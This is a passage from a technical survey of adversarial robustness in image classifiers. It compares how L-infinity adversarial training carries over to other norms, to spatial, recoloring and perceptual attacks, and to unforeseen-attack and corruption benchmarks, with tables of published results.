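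A larger network does not always help in the other norms. The WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal's group trained with outside images is more robust than their WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, but in Croce and Hein's tests it scored 0.3 points lower in L2 and 2.7 points lower in L1.

Even where their scores have risen, L-infinity-trained models remain far less robust in other norms than models trained for those norms. Gowal's group also trained a WideResNet-70-16 for the L2 norm in 2020, and it scored 81.7% in the L2 test, almost 11 points above the newer L-infinity-trained leaders. In the L1 norm, Croce and Hein reached 70.2%, about 59 points above those leaders, by briefly fine-tuning the L-infinity-trained version of the network on L1 attacks. The same fine-tuning reduced its accuracy at 8/255 from 65.6% to 33.9%.

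L-infinity progress may still help indirectly, by providing better networks to fine-tune. Croce and Hein gave five L-infinity-trained networks the same three passes of E-AT:

| Network | 8/255 before | 8/255 after | L2 after | L1 after | Union after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom's group | 50.9% | 46.0% | 70.1% | 49.2% | 43.4% |
| WideResNet-34-20, Gowal's group | 56.6% | 49.3% | 71.8% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
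| WideResNet-28-10, Carmon's group | 59.1% | 52.6% | 74.7% | 54.0% | 48.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Gowal's group | 62.9% | 53.9% | 76.0% | 56.9% | 50.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal's group | 65.6% | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |

The networks rank in the same order after fine-tuning as before, and a lead of almost 15 points at 8/255 shrinks to about eight in union accuracy. But L2-trained networks show a similar rise after the same fine-tuning, from 41.7% union accuracy for a ResNet-50 to 49.7% for a WideResNet-70-16 trained with outside images. Larger networks and more data therefore probably account for most of the improvement, and starting from L-infinity training adds less than two points.

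## Whether robustness carries over to spatial and perceptual changes

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely alters how it looks, but it gives every pixel its neighbour's value. At an edge, where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, a value can change by far more than the 8 steps the convention allows. The table shows six grey pixels running from a dark background onto a bright object.

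| Version | Pixel values | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200 | – |
| Moved right by one pixel | 40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200 | 160 steps |
| Moved right by a twentieth of a pixel | 40, 40, 40, 192, 200, 200 | 8 steps |
| Noise within the budget | 48, 32, 48, 192, 208, 192 | 8 steps |

The one-pixel shift changes some pixel values by twenty times the budget. If the software blends neighbouring values for fractional shifts, this edge can move only a twentieth of a pixel within the budget. In a patch of sky where brightness changes by less than 8 steps from one pixel to the next, a full one-pixel shift stays within the budget.

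The one-pixel shift can also exceed the usual L2 and L1 budgets. If the edge runs from top to bottom of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift changes 32 × 3 = 96 values by 160 steps each. Its L2 size is about 6.1, twelve times the usual budget, and its L1 size is about 60, five times the usual budget. A network could therefore pass the tests in all three norms and still fail on the shifted image.

### Rotations and shifts

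Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate a CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction, about a tenth of its width. They tried 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image, and counted the network as failing on an image if it misclassified any of them. Their network trained against L-infinity perturbations was similar to the Mądry group's.

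| Training | Unaltered | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| L-infinity | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% |

L-infinity training made almost no difference to robustness against shifts or rotations alone. The L-infinity-trained network kept 74% of its initially correct answers under the worst shift and 26% under the worst rotation, compared with 71% and 27% for the ordinary network. It did slightly better against combinations of the two, but its 6.0% is still below the 10% expected from guessing.

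These failures can occur without a determined attacker, since one random rotation and shift within the same limits lowered the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 58.3% and the ordinary network's to 60.9%. Cropping isn't the main cause either. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep all of each image in the frame, the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on such images still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

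People would notice a 30-degree rotation but still recognize the animal or vehicle, so the original label would still fit. The limits of 30 degrees and 3 pixels are as much a matter of judgement as 8/255. Both the L-infinity-trained network and the ordinary one would probably score higher with a limit of 5 degrees.

Gradient attacks are also less reliable at finding harmful rotations and shifts than at finding harmful pixel noise. An attacker who rotates and shifts an image controls only three numbers, rather than 3,072 pixel values. Yet 200 gradient steps left the ordinary network with 62.7% accuracy, while ten random tries left it with 20.1% and the full search with 2.8%. As the angle or shift varies, the loss has many small peaks where a gradient attack gets stuck. PGD rarely has this problem with L-infinity noise, but an evaluator who used the same kind of attack on rotations would greatly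 overestimate a network's robustness.

The last two rows of the table show that networks can learn to resist these changes. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts took about six times as long as ordinary training and raised accuracy against the full search to 69.2%. Engstrom and colleagues raised it to about 82% by giving the network several randomly transformed copies of each test image and taking the most common answer.

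### Training for noise and rotation together

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to L-infinity noise can conflict with robustness to rotations, and also measured this conflict on CIFAR-10. They used the same rotations and shifts, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 as in their L1 experiments.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | Rotation and shift | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
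| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both, average loss | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| Both, worse loss | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Neither kind of training gave useful protection against the other attack. The network trained on rotations and shifts misclassified every image under L-infinity noise, and the L-infinity-trained network was only three points better than the ordinary one against rotations and shifts.

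Training on both L-infinity perturbations and spatial changes reduces L-infinity accuracy surprisingly little. The worse-loss method lowered it by 1.4 points and raised accuracy against rotations and shifts by more than 66 points. Union accuracy was about five points below the 71.0% possible if the two goals did not conflict. Most L-infinity-trained networks are vulnerable to rotation mainly because their training did not include it.

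Some of that five-point loss may come from how the networks learn. Rotating or shifting an image leaves black areas at its edges, which reveal the attack. A program could detect these areas and send each image to the more suitable of the two specialist networks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the highest average accuracy they could hope for over the two attacks, which works out at 76.8%. The network trained on the average loss reached 73.0%, so it had not learned this simple rule.

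An attacker can also combine a smaller rotation with weaker noise, for example by rotating an image up to 15 degrees, shifting it up to 1.5 pixels and changing pixel values by up to 2/255. These combinations lowered the best network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, whereas mixing L-infinity with L1 noise had lowered a similar network's accuracy by only about three points. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that pixel noise and rotation do roughly additive damage. A good score against each attack separately is therefore a weaker guide to resistance against a mixture when one of the attacks moves pixels.

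### Warping and recoloring

Rotation moves all the pixels together, but the attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) can move each one separately. Each pixel in the new image takes its value from a nearby point in the original, so the attacker chooses a horizontal and a vertical displacement for each of the 1,024 pixels. If the point lies between pixels, the attack blends the four closest values.

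To keep the warp smooth, the attack minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \tau \sum_{p}\sum_{q\,\text{next to}\,p} \text{difference between the displacements of } p \text{ and } q .$$

The first term falls as the network's output moves towards the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second is zero when all pixels move together and grows when neighbours move differently, and τ sets its weight. The attack discourages visible tears in the image but sets no fixed limit on how far pixels can move. It made two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on about 99% of images, and Xiao and colleagues report that people could hardly tell the altered images from the originals.

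Laidlaw and Feizi's attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) changes colours instead of positions, using a single rule to replace each colour with another throughout the picture. It can make every pixel of a certain red slightly lighter, but it can't lighten one such pixel and darken the next. Similar colours must also change in similar ways. Because shapes and shading survive, the attack can make larger changes than pixel noise without becoming obvious. When applied directly to red, green and blue values, it may change each by up to about 25 steps, three times the standard budget.

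A stronger version uses CIELUV, a colour scale that separates brightness from hue and on which equal distances correspond to colour differences that look roughly equal to people. It lowered an ordinary network's accuracy to 3.0%. Accuracy was only 4.1% when all pictures were converted to black and white before classification, because the attack could still change brightness.

Laidlaw and Feizi then attacked networks with different training, using the CIELUV version for recoloring:

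| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 8/255 | Recoloring | Warping | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 53.6% | 59.2% | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Recoloring | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Warping | 82.7% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| All three combined | 88.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

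L-infinity training carried over well to recoloring, giving slightly better protection than training on recoloring itself. Laidlaw and Feizi think it carried over because both attacks change pixel values in place, while warping moves features from one pixel to another. It probably also helps that the recoloring attacker is more limited, since the attack must change all pixels of one colour in the same way. Training on recoloring gave little protection against L-infinity attacks, and the network trained that way kept only 5.7% accuracy at 8/255.

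Warping is a harder test for L-infinity-trained networks, though they still did much better than the ordinary network. The scores depend heavily on the experiment. A year later, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50, a larger network. The L-infinity-trained version kept 54.5% accuracy against recoloring, close to the earlier result, but only 4.8% against warping.

The low L-infinity score of the L-infinity-trained network in the table should also be interpreted with some caution, because the network was small and half of its adversarial training images were unaltered. The TRADES network was larger, so its better scores can't all come from the training method. But TRADES also led in the 2020 comparison, by 3.5 points at 8/255, 4.4 points against warping and 6.1 points against recoloring. These gains suggest that progress on the 8/255 test can bring some progress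 against other kinds of change. The strongest L-infinity-trained network in either study scored 53.6% at 8/255, about 20 points below the current leader, so the two studies don't show whether later gains carried over in the same way.

The combined attack defeated almost every network, including one trained against it. An attacker can greatly darken a whole picture by recoloring it, then adjust individual pixels with a small L-infinity change, producing images that neither attack could produce alone. Adding warping makes still more images possible.

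### Moving brightness between pixels

A single budget based on Wasserstein distance can cover many spatial changes. This distance treats brightness as material that an attacker can move from pixel to pixel, and measures the least work needed to turn one image into another. Both images must have the same total brightness, which the calculation sets to 1. Moving a tenth of it by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1, as does moving a twentieth by two pixels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, used this distance with a budget of 0.1.

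The changes allowed by the Wasserstein budget of 0.1 only partly overlap with those allowed by the 8/255 budget. In a row of 16 white pixels followed by 16 black ones, each white pixel holds a sixteenth of the brightness. Moving the brightness of the last white pixel to its black neighbour gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.06, which is within the Wasserstein budget, but it changes two pixel values by 255 steps. Dimming every white pixel by 8 steps and brightening every black one by 8 stays within the 8/255 budget, but it moves about 3.1% of the brightness an average of 16 pixels. That gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.5, five times the Wasserstein budget.

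A budget of 0.1 also allows only small shifts. Moving an object on a black background by one pixel moves all the brightness in the picture, which requires a budget of 1. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows a shift of only a tenth of a pixel, far less than the 3-pixel shifts in the rotation experiments.

Under this budget, Wong and colleagues lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network trained to be provably robust in the L-infinity norm fell only from 66% to 61%, and that of a network they trained on Wasserstein attacks fell from 80.7% to 76%. The L-infinity network thus kept about 92% of its initial accuracy, nearly as much as the 94% kept by the Wasserstein-trained network.

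This is the best result for L-infinity training among the spatial attacks, but the attack was weaker than its budget allowed. PGD's projection step is easy for L-infinity changes, but an exact Wasserstein projection requires planning how to move brightness between every pair of pixels, about a million pairs for each colour of a CIFAR-10 image. Wong and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation and allowed brightness to move only between nearby pixels. All of their altered images were within the budget.

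*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) checked the approximation at budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 by computing exact distances. The images were always much closer to the originals than the budget allowed, so the attack was substantially weaker than it could have been. A full-strength attack at 0.1 might lower the scores of 61% and 76%, perhaps by different amounts. The result shows that L-infinity training helps against small movements of brightness, but not how much.

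### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

Training on each kind of change separately requires predicting which kinds an attacker will use. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi instead tried to cover every image that people would see as similar to the original. They replaced the norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images.

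LPIPS records the network's internal signals at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, and each position has a list of numbers that measure how strongly the network has detected various features there. LPIPS rescales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results for all layers into one long list φ(x). The distance is

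$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

Suppose a layer has 16 × 16 positions and detects two features, and a change to the image turns the signals at one position from (3, 4) into (4, 3). Rescaling both pairs to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. Dividing by 16 gives a distance of about 0.018 if nothing else changes. If the same change occurs at every position, the distance is about 0.28. Turning (3, 4) into (6, 8) adds nothing to the distance, because the ratio between the two features stays the same.

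Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi found that L-infinity and L2 distances varied enormously between kinds of attack, while LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people found about equally noticeable. An L-infinity budget large enough to include warping would also let the attacker add enough noise to obscure the picture. An LPIPS budget can include warping and recoloring and still be small enough for a network to learn.

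Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), uses the same nested problem as ordinary adversarial training, with LPIPS in place of the norm. During training, the attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximizes

$$L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big),$$

where L measures how close the network is to a wrong answer. The penalty is zero inside the budget ε and grows steadily outside it. One version of PAT computes LPIPS with the network that is learning to classify. The other uses AlexNet, an older image classifier, which the team trained on CIFAR-10 beforehand.

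The table compares both versions against L-infinity training. L-infinity and L2 accuracy are measured with AutoAttack, at budgets of 8/255 and 1 respectively. The last column gives accuracy against the team's strongest perceptual attack, at an LPIPS budget of 0.5. The union column excludes that attack.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recoloring | Union | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
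| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 9.2% | 60.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT with its own network is 19 points less accurate at 8/255 than L-infinity training, but almost 42 points more accurate against warping and more than 16 points more accurate against recoloring. Its 30.2% accuracy at 8/255 would place it well below the Mądry group's 2017 network on the leaderboard, even though it is far more robust against the other three attacks. Using AlexNet instead raises accuracy against warping further, to 64.5%, but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by another 11 points.

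The paper's headline result is that PAT nearly doubles average accuracy on unseen attacks, from 26% to 49%, but this comparison averages over different attacks for different networks. PAT's average includes L-infinity accuracy, for instance, which is left out of the average for an L-infinity-trained network. PAT keeps its advantage in a fairer comparison using L2, warping and recoloring, which neither method trained on. On these attacks, L-infinity training averages 26.2%, TRADES 31.0%, and the two versions of PAT 50.8% and 55.1%.

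PAT also did at least as well against the union of the four attacks as training directly on the worst of them, and took a quarter of the time to train. It beat networks trained on a single attack even when tested on that attack. A network trained on warping scored 53.9% against warping, about ten points below PAT with AlexNet. This gap suggests that the warping-trained network had not learned its task well, so the scores of networks trained on a single attack may be a poor guide to the best accuracy possible.

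On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the team set budgets that people found similarly noticeable and added an attack on the signals that JPEG compression uses. PAT lost less accuracy against L-infinity changes here, scoring 45.0% with its own network, compared with 55.7% for L-infinity training. Its union accuracy over five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 0.5% for L-infinity training and 12.3% for L2 training. None of the five attacks rotated the image, so PAT's gains against warping do not show that it would withstand a 30-degree rotation.

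### Choosing a perceptual budget

The last column of the CIFAR-10 table shows a weakness of the new test. At a budget of 0.5, the strongest perceptual attack left every network with less than 10% accuracy, including those trained to resist it. Liang and colleagues had already shown through measurements that this budget was far too large for one ImageNet-100 network, and they also found weaknesses in the attacks.

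Their solver can handle almost any distance that has a gradient nearly everywhere. It combines thousands of limits, such as keeping each pixel between 0 and 1, into a few conditions. It also checks whether the final image satisfies them and whether further searching is likely to help. The team compared it with three attacks from the PAT paper on all 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100, using the same network, trained with the AlexNet version of PAT, for every attack.

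| Attack | Succeeded within the budget | Ended outside the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adapted to LPIPS | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Fast attack used in PAT training | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| Strongest attack from the PAT paper | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Liang team's solver | 100% | 0.0% |

An evaluator who used only the adapted version of PGD might have concluded that the network resisted attack on 61.5% of the images, when its true robust accuracy was zero. The strongest original attack had already brought the score close to zero, so the new solver changed it by only three points.

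Liang and colleagues consider 0.5 too large, but they do not show that it allows changes people would object to. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network also fails at L-infinity changes far smaller than 8/255, and nobody takes that as evidence that 8/255 is too large. Whether a perceptual budget is too large depends on what people see in the altered images, which a solver cannot measure. The objection also does not affect PAT's results against warping and recoloring, because those tests did not use the 0.5 budget.

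A perceptual budget is harder to interpret than a pixel budget because it depends on the network that defines the distance. If activations are never negative, two images' activations at one layer, scaled to unit length, can be at most √2 apart. The greatest possible LPIPS distance over K compared layers is therefore √(2K), or about 3.2 for five layers and 6.3 for twenty. A distance of 0.5 can thus mean quite different things for two networks, even apart from differences in which features matter to each. In the version of PAT that measures distance with the network being trained, the meaning of the budget also changes during training.

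Checking an LPIPS claim also requires the same measuring network with the same weights, rather than just subtracting two images. Researchers could avoid choosing a single budget by plotting accuracy at every distance, but they would still have to agree on one measuring network to compare the curves.

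## Whether the score predicts resistance to unforeseen attacks

An unforeseen attack is one that played no part in training or tuning the defense. Rotations, for example, are not unforeseen for a network that was trained on them. Any protection against an unforeseen attack has to come from robustness to something else, and several groups have measured this protection by testing many networks against many such attacks.

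It is easy to confuse two things in their results. Networks with higher standard scores may or may not do better against an unforeseen attack, and all of them may or may not keep a useful level of accuracy. An invented example keeps the two apart:

| | Standard score | Unforeseen attack A | Unforeseen attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 45% | 10% | 60% |
| Network 2 | 55% | 13% | 58% |
| Network 3 | 65% | 16% | 61% |
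| Network 4 | 75% | 19% | 59% |

Across the four networks, accuracy against attack A rises three points for every ten points of standard score, so the standard score predicts it perfectly. But the best network classifies only 19% of the images correctly, and if the trend continued, a network with a perfect standard score would reach only 26.5%. All four networks do much better against attack B, but their accuracy has zero correlation with the standard score, so the score doesn't help in choosing among them.

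### Attacks of matched strength

Nobody can say in advance how much artificial fog is equivalent to noise of 8/255. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares each result with that of networks trained to resist the same attack. The study covers 48 networks trained against eight attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Two of the attacks were L-infinity and L2 noise, and the other six served as unforeseen attacks for networks trained against those two: L1 noise, a smooth warp, changes to the signals that JPEG compression stores, and artificial fog, snow and striped texture. The fog attack, for example, adjusts the settings of a fog-drawing program until the picture fools the network.

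A network's score against attack A covers six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{network's accuracy against } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training against } A}.$$

A network that averages 30% accuracy over the six strengths scores 50 if networks trained against the attack average 60%. For each attack, Kang's team chose six strengths that made it about as hard to resist as L-infinity noise. They chose from a range that starts where a network trained against the attack loses almost no accuracy, and ends where that network's accuracy falls below 25% or the pictures begin to confuse people. Testing a range of strengths matters because one L2-trained network seemed to resist small warps well but failed against larger ones.

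The table shows their results for L-infinity training. The last column is the average over the six unforeseen attacks.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

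L-infinity training clearly helps against attacks not used in training, and a training budget of 8/255 is close to the best choice in this experiment. Above 8/255, however, the unforeseen score falls while the L-infinity score stays high. The network trained at 32/255 scores 16 points higher than the one trained at 4/255 in the L-infinity test, but more than ten points lower against unforeseen attacks. Lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of this drop, because the relative decline was about 16% for that accuracy and 25% for the unforeseen score.

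L2 training did better, with an unforeseen score of up to 50.7, although its L-infinity score was then only 79.6. Training against both norms took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Both unforeseen scores were well below the scores above 90 that networks often reached on an attack they were trained against. Some methods that use no attacks in training also helped a little. AugMix, which blends random ordinary edits of each training picture, raised one network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2.

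### Networks with no L-infinity robustness

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; revised 2023) expanded this benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to 19 attacks outside the usual norms in its 2023 revision. The main score is the average accuracy against eight core attacks at one medium strength, with no adjustment for how hard each attack is to resist. Besides warps, snow, texture and JPEG changes, the core attacks include overlaid wood grain, coloured polygons, uneven pixelation, and horizontal bars with shifted colours. Each attack uses PGD to adjust its own settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

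The team also checked whether people could still label the attacked pictures. The majority vote of four raters was correct for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for the attack with shifted colour bars. Most of the networks' errors were therefore on pictures that people could still label correctly.

| Network and training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
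|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

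Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy against unforeseen attacks rose with robustness in the usual norms. This pattern does not hold when ordinary networks are included. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network with extensive pretraining, has no L-infinity robustness, yet it is almost twice as accurate against the unforeseen attacks as the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255. A network can therefore do comparatively well on this benchmark without L-infinity robustness.

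DINOv2, which was trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, has the highest unforeseen score, 27.7%, but this score is less reliable than ConvNeXt-V2-large's. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's L-infinity accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%. The eight unforeseen attacks also search with PGD, so a stronger search might lower the 27.7% too. ConvNeXt-V2-large gives firmer evidence because plain PGD was enough to reduce its L-infinity accuracy to zero.

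### The average attack and the worst one

An average over many attacks can hide one that defeats every network. *MultiRobustBench* reports both the average and the worst case for 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. It tests them against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded noise, recoloring, two kinds of warp, JPEG changes and perceptual attacks, at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The benchmark divides each network's accuracy under each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained against the same attack, then multiplies by 100.

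The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30, so every network fell below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing under at least one attack. Warps were the hardest attacks to resist. An L-infinity-trained network from Rebuffi's group had the highest score against one kind of warp, at only 38.48. That network ranked seventh by average score, while the same group's L2-trained network ranked second.

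The benchmark's developers also varied one choice at a time within perceptual adversarial training. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the developers suggest larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on. Adding a million generated images raised the average score to 69.14, higher than any network on the leaderboard, but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became less resistant to one kind of warp.

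### Correlations across hundreds of networks

With only 16 networks, a correlation could easily arise by chance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, collected 706 networks, of which 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. They removed the clearly inferior ones, leaving 557 of the 706. They tested each L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network against six unforeseen attacks: L-infinity noise at 12/255, L2 noise at 0.5, recoloring, warping, and two perceptual attacks with an LPIPS budget of 0.5.

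For each attack, the team fitted a straight line relating the networks' standard scores to their accuracy against that attack. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in accuracy between networks that the line accounts for.

| Unforeseen attack | How well the 8/255 score predicts accuracy |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, 12/255 | Strongly (R² above 0.7) |
| L2, 0.5 | Strongly (R² above 0.7) |
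| Recoloring | Well |
| Weaker perceptual attack | Poorly |
| Stronger perceptual attack | Not at all (R² near 0) |
| Warping | Not at all (R² near 0) |

This agrees with the smaller studies of other norms and of recoloring. It also shows that whether the score predicts resistance to unforeseen attacks depends on which attacks are averaged, since two of the six closely resemble the standard test.

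R² can also be near zero because an attack is too strong to separate the networks. At the same budget of 0.5, the stronger perceptual attack reduced both of Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's L-infinity-trained networks to zero accuracy, so a correlation might appear at a smaller budget. Those two networks also did badly against warping, which may have weakened the correlation there too.

Accuracy against unforeseen attacks is low even where the standard score predicts it. L-infinity-trained networks on CIFAR-10 were on average 18 percentage points less accurate against the six unforeseen attacks than against the standard one. One ResNet-18 trained with PGD was 49.4% accurate at 8/255 and averaged 45.5% against the two norm-bounded unforeseen attacks, but only 19.1% against the other four. Li and colleagues extended their fitted line to a perfect standard score, where it predicts 52% accuracy over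 the six attacks. This prediction assumes that networks with standard scores far higher than any in the study would follow the same line.

### Size, data and unusual training methods

The leaderboard's gains came from several sources, and some carry over to unforeseen attacks better than others. The table lists some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Li's team tested, and the last column gives each network's average over the six unforeseen attacks.

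| Training method and network | Unaltered | 8/255 | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 52.6% | 26.5% |
| PGD with early stopping, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.5% | 27.8% |
| Hypersphere embedding, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.1% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| DyART, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6% | 64.7% | 37.0% |
| Generated images, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% | 35.2% |
| Adaptive smoothing, two networks combined | 95.2% | 69.5% | 46.7% |
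| Generated images, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 70.7% | 35.8% |

The smaller network trained on generated images scores 14.7 points higher than TRADES at 8/255 and 8.7 points higher against unforeseen attacks. The gain against unforeseen attacks is thus more than half the gain at 8/255, though the training methods differ in other ways too. The larger network with the same kind of training scores another 3.4 points higher at 8/255 but only 0.6 higher against unforeseen attacks. In separate tests, Li's team also found that larger networks gained much more on the standard test than on the unforeseen one, while extra data helped on both.

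Kaufmann's team also found that changing the training data helped on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES at 4/255 scored 37.3% against the eight attacks. Mixing its training images with complex patterns, a technique called PixMix, raised the score to 45.1%. A network of the same design trained on 50 million generated images at the same budget scored 51.5%.

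Higher accuracy on unaltered images explains some of the gains, but not most of them. TRADES keeps about 31% of its initially correct answers under the unforeseen attacks, and the largest network in the table keeps about 38%. If that network had kept only 31%, it would have scored about 29%, so its higher accuracy on unaltered images accounts for less than three points of its nine-point lead over TRADES.

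Two WideResNet-34-20 networks in the table have the same size, almost the same accuracy on unaltered images and almost the same score at 8/255, yet they differ by more than 18 points against unforeseen attacks. The one that does better against those attacks uses hypersphere embedding, which compares the directions of a network's internal features and ignores their lengths. That network ranks 70th on the standard test but third when Li's team average its results over unforeseen attacks and shifted datasets.

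Li's team measure such differences by subtracting the unforeseen accuracy that the fitted line predicts from the accuracy a network achieves. Hypersphere embedding is 16.2 points above the line, the max-margin training of Ding's group 10.7, and adaptive smoothing 9.4. These exceptions weaken the standard score as a predictor. The correlation between the standard and unforeseen scores is 0.50 across all 20 L-infinity-trained networks in the paper's main comparison, but 0.89 when hypersphere embedding and adaptive smoothing are excluded.

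The exceptions still need testing with stronger attacks. Liang's team showed that perceptual attacks vary greatly in strength, so a method could look unusually robust just because it obstructs one kind of search.

The attack strengths also make it hard to compare training norms in this benchmark. Under unforeseen attacks, L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks lost 42 points on average, while L-infinity-trained ones lost 18. This seems to contradict the advantage Kang's team found for L2 training, but the L2-trained networks started from higher scores on their own test and faced a different pair of norm-bounded attacks, L-infinity noise at 8/255 and L2 noise at 1. The best network of each kind ended at nearly the same unforeseen accuracy, 36.7% for L2 and 35.8% for L-infinity.

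### Common corruptions

Developers may also not have planned for blur, sensor noise, fog and heavy compression. Researchers call these changes to pictures common corruptions, and no attacker has chosen them to cause errors. Croce and colleagues found on RobustBench that more robust networks also tended to classify corrupted pictures better. Li's team object on the OODRobustBench website that this analysis covered only 39 networks and three kinds of shift.

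Their own larger collection supports the finding on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise with an R² of 0.84 for adversarially trained networks, compared with nearly zero for ordinary ones. Li's team attribute the difference to adversarial training improving accuracy on corrupted pictures, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found. Noise harms ordinary networks by very different amounts, and adversarial training reduces both the harm and the differences.

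However, training designed for image corruptions works better against them than adversarial training does. One of Kireev's ResNet-18 networks averaged 80.3% accuracy on corrupted and newly collected images, compared with 64.6% for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD at 8/255. But Kireev's network was only 0.1% accurate under attack at 8/255, so neither kind of robustness guaranteed the other.

On ImageNet, L-infinity training can even make networks more vulnerable to image corruptions. Kaufmann's team compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet images. They also ran each of their own eight attacks twice, once with random settings and once with settings optimized to fool the network.

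| Training | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimized settings |
|---|---|---|---|
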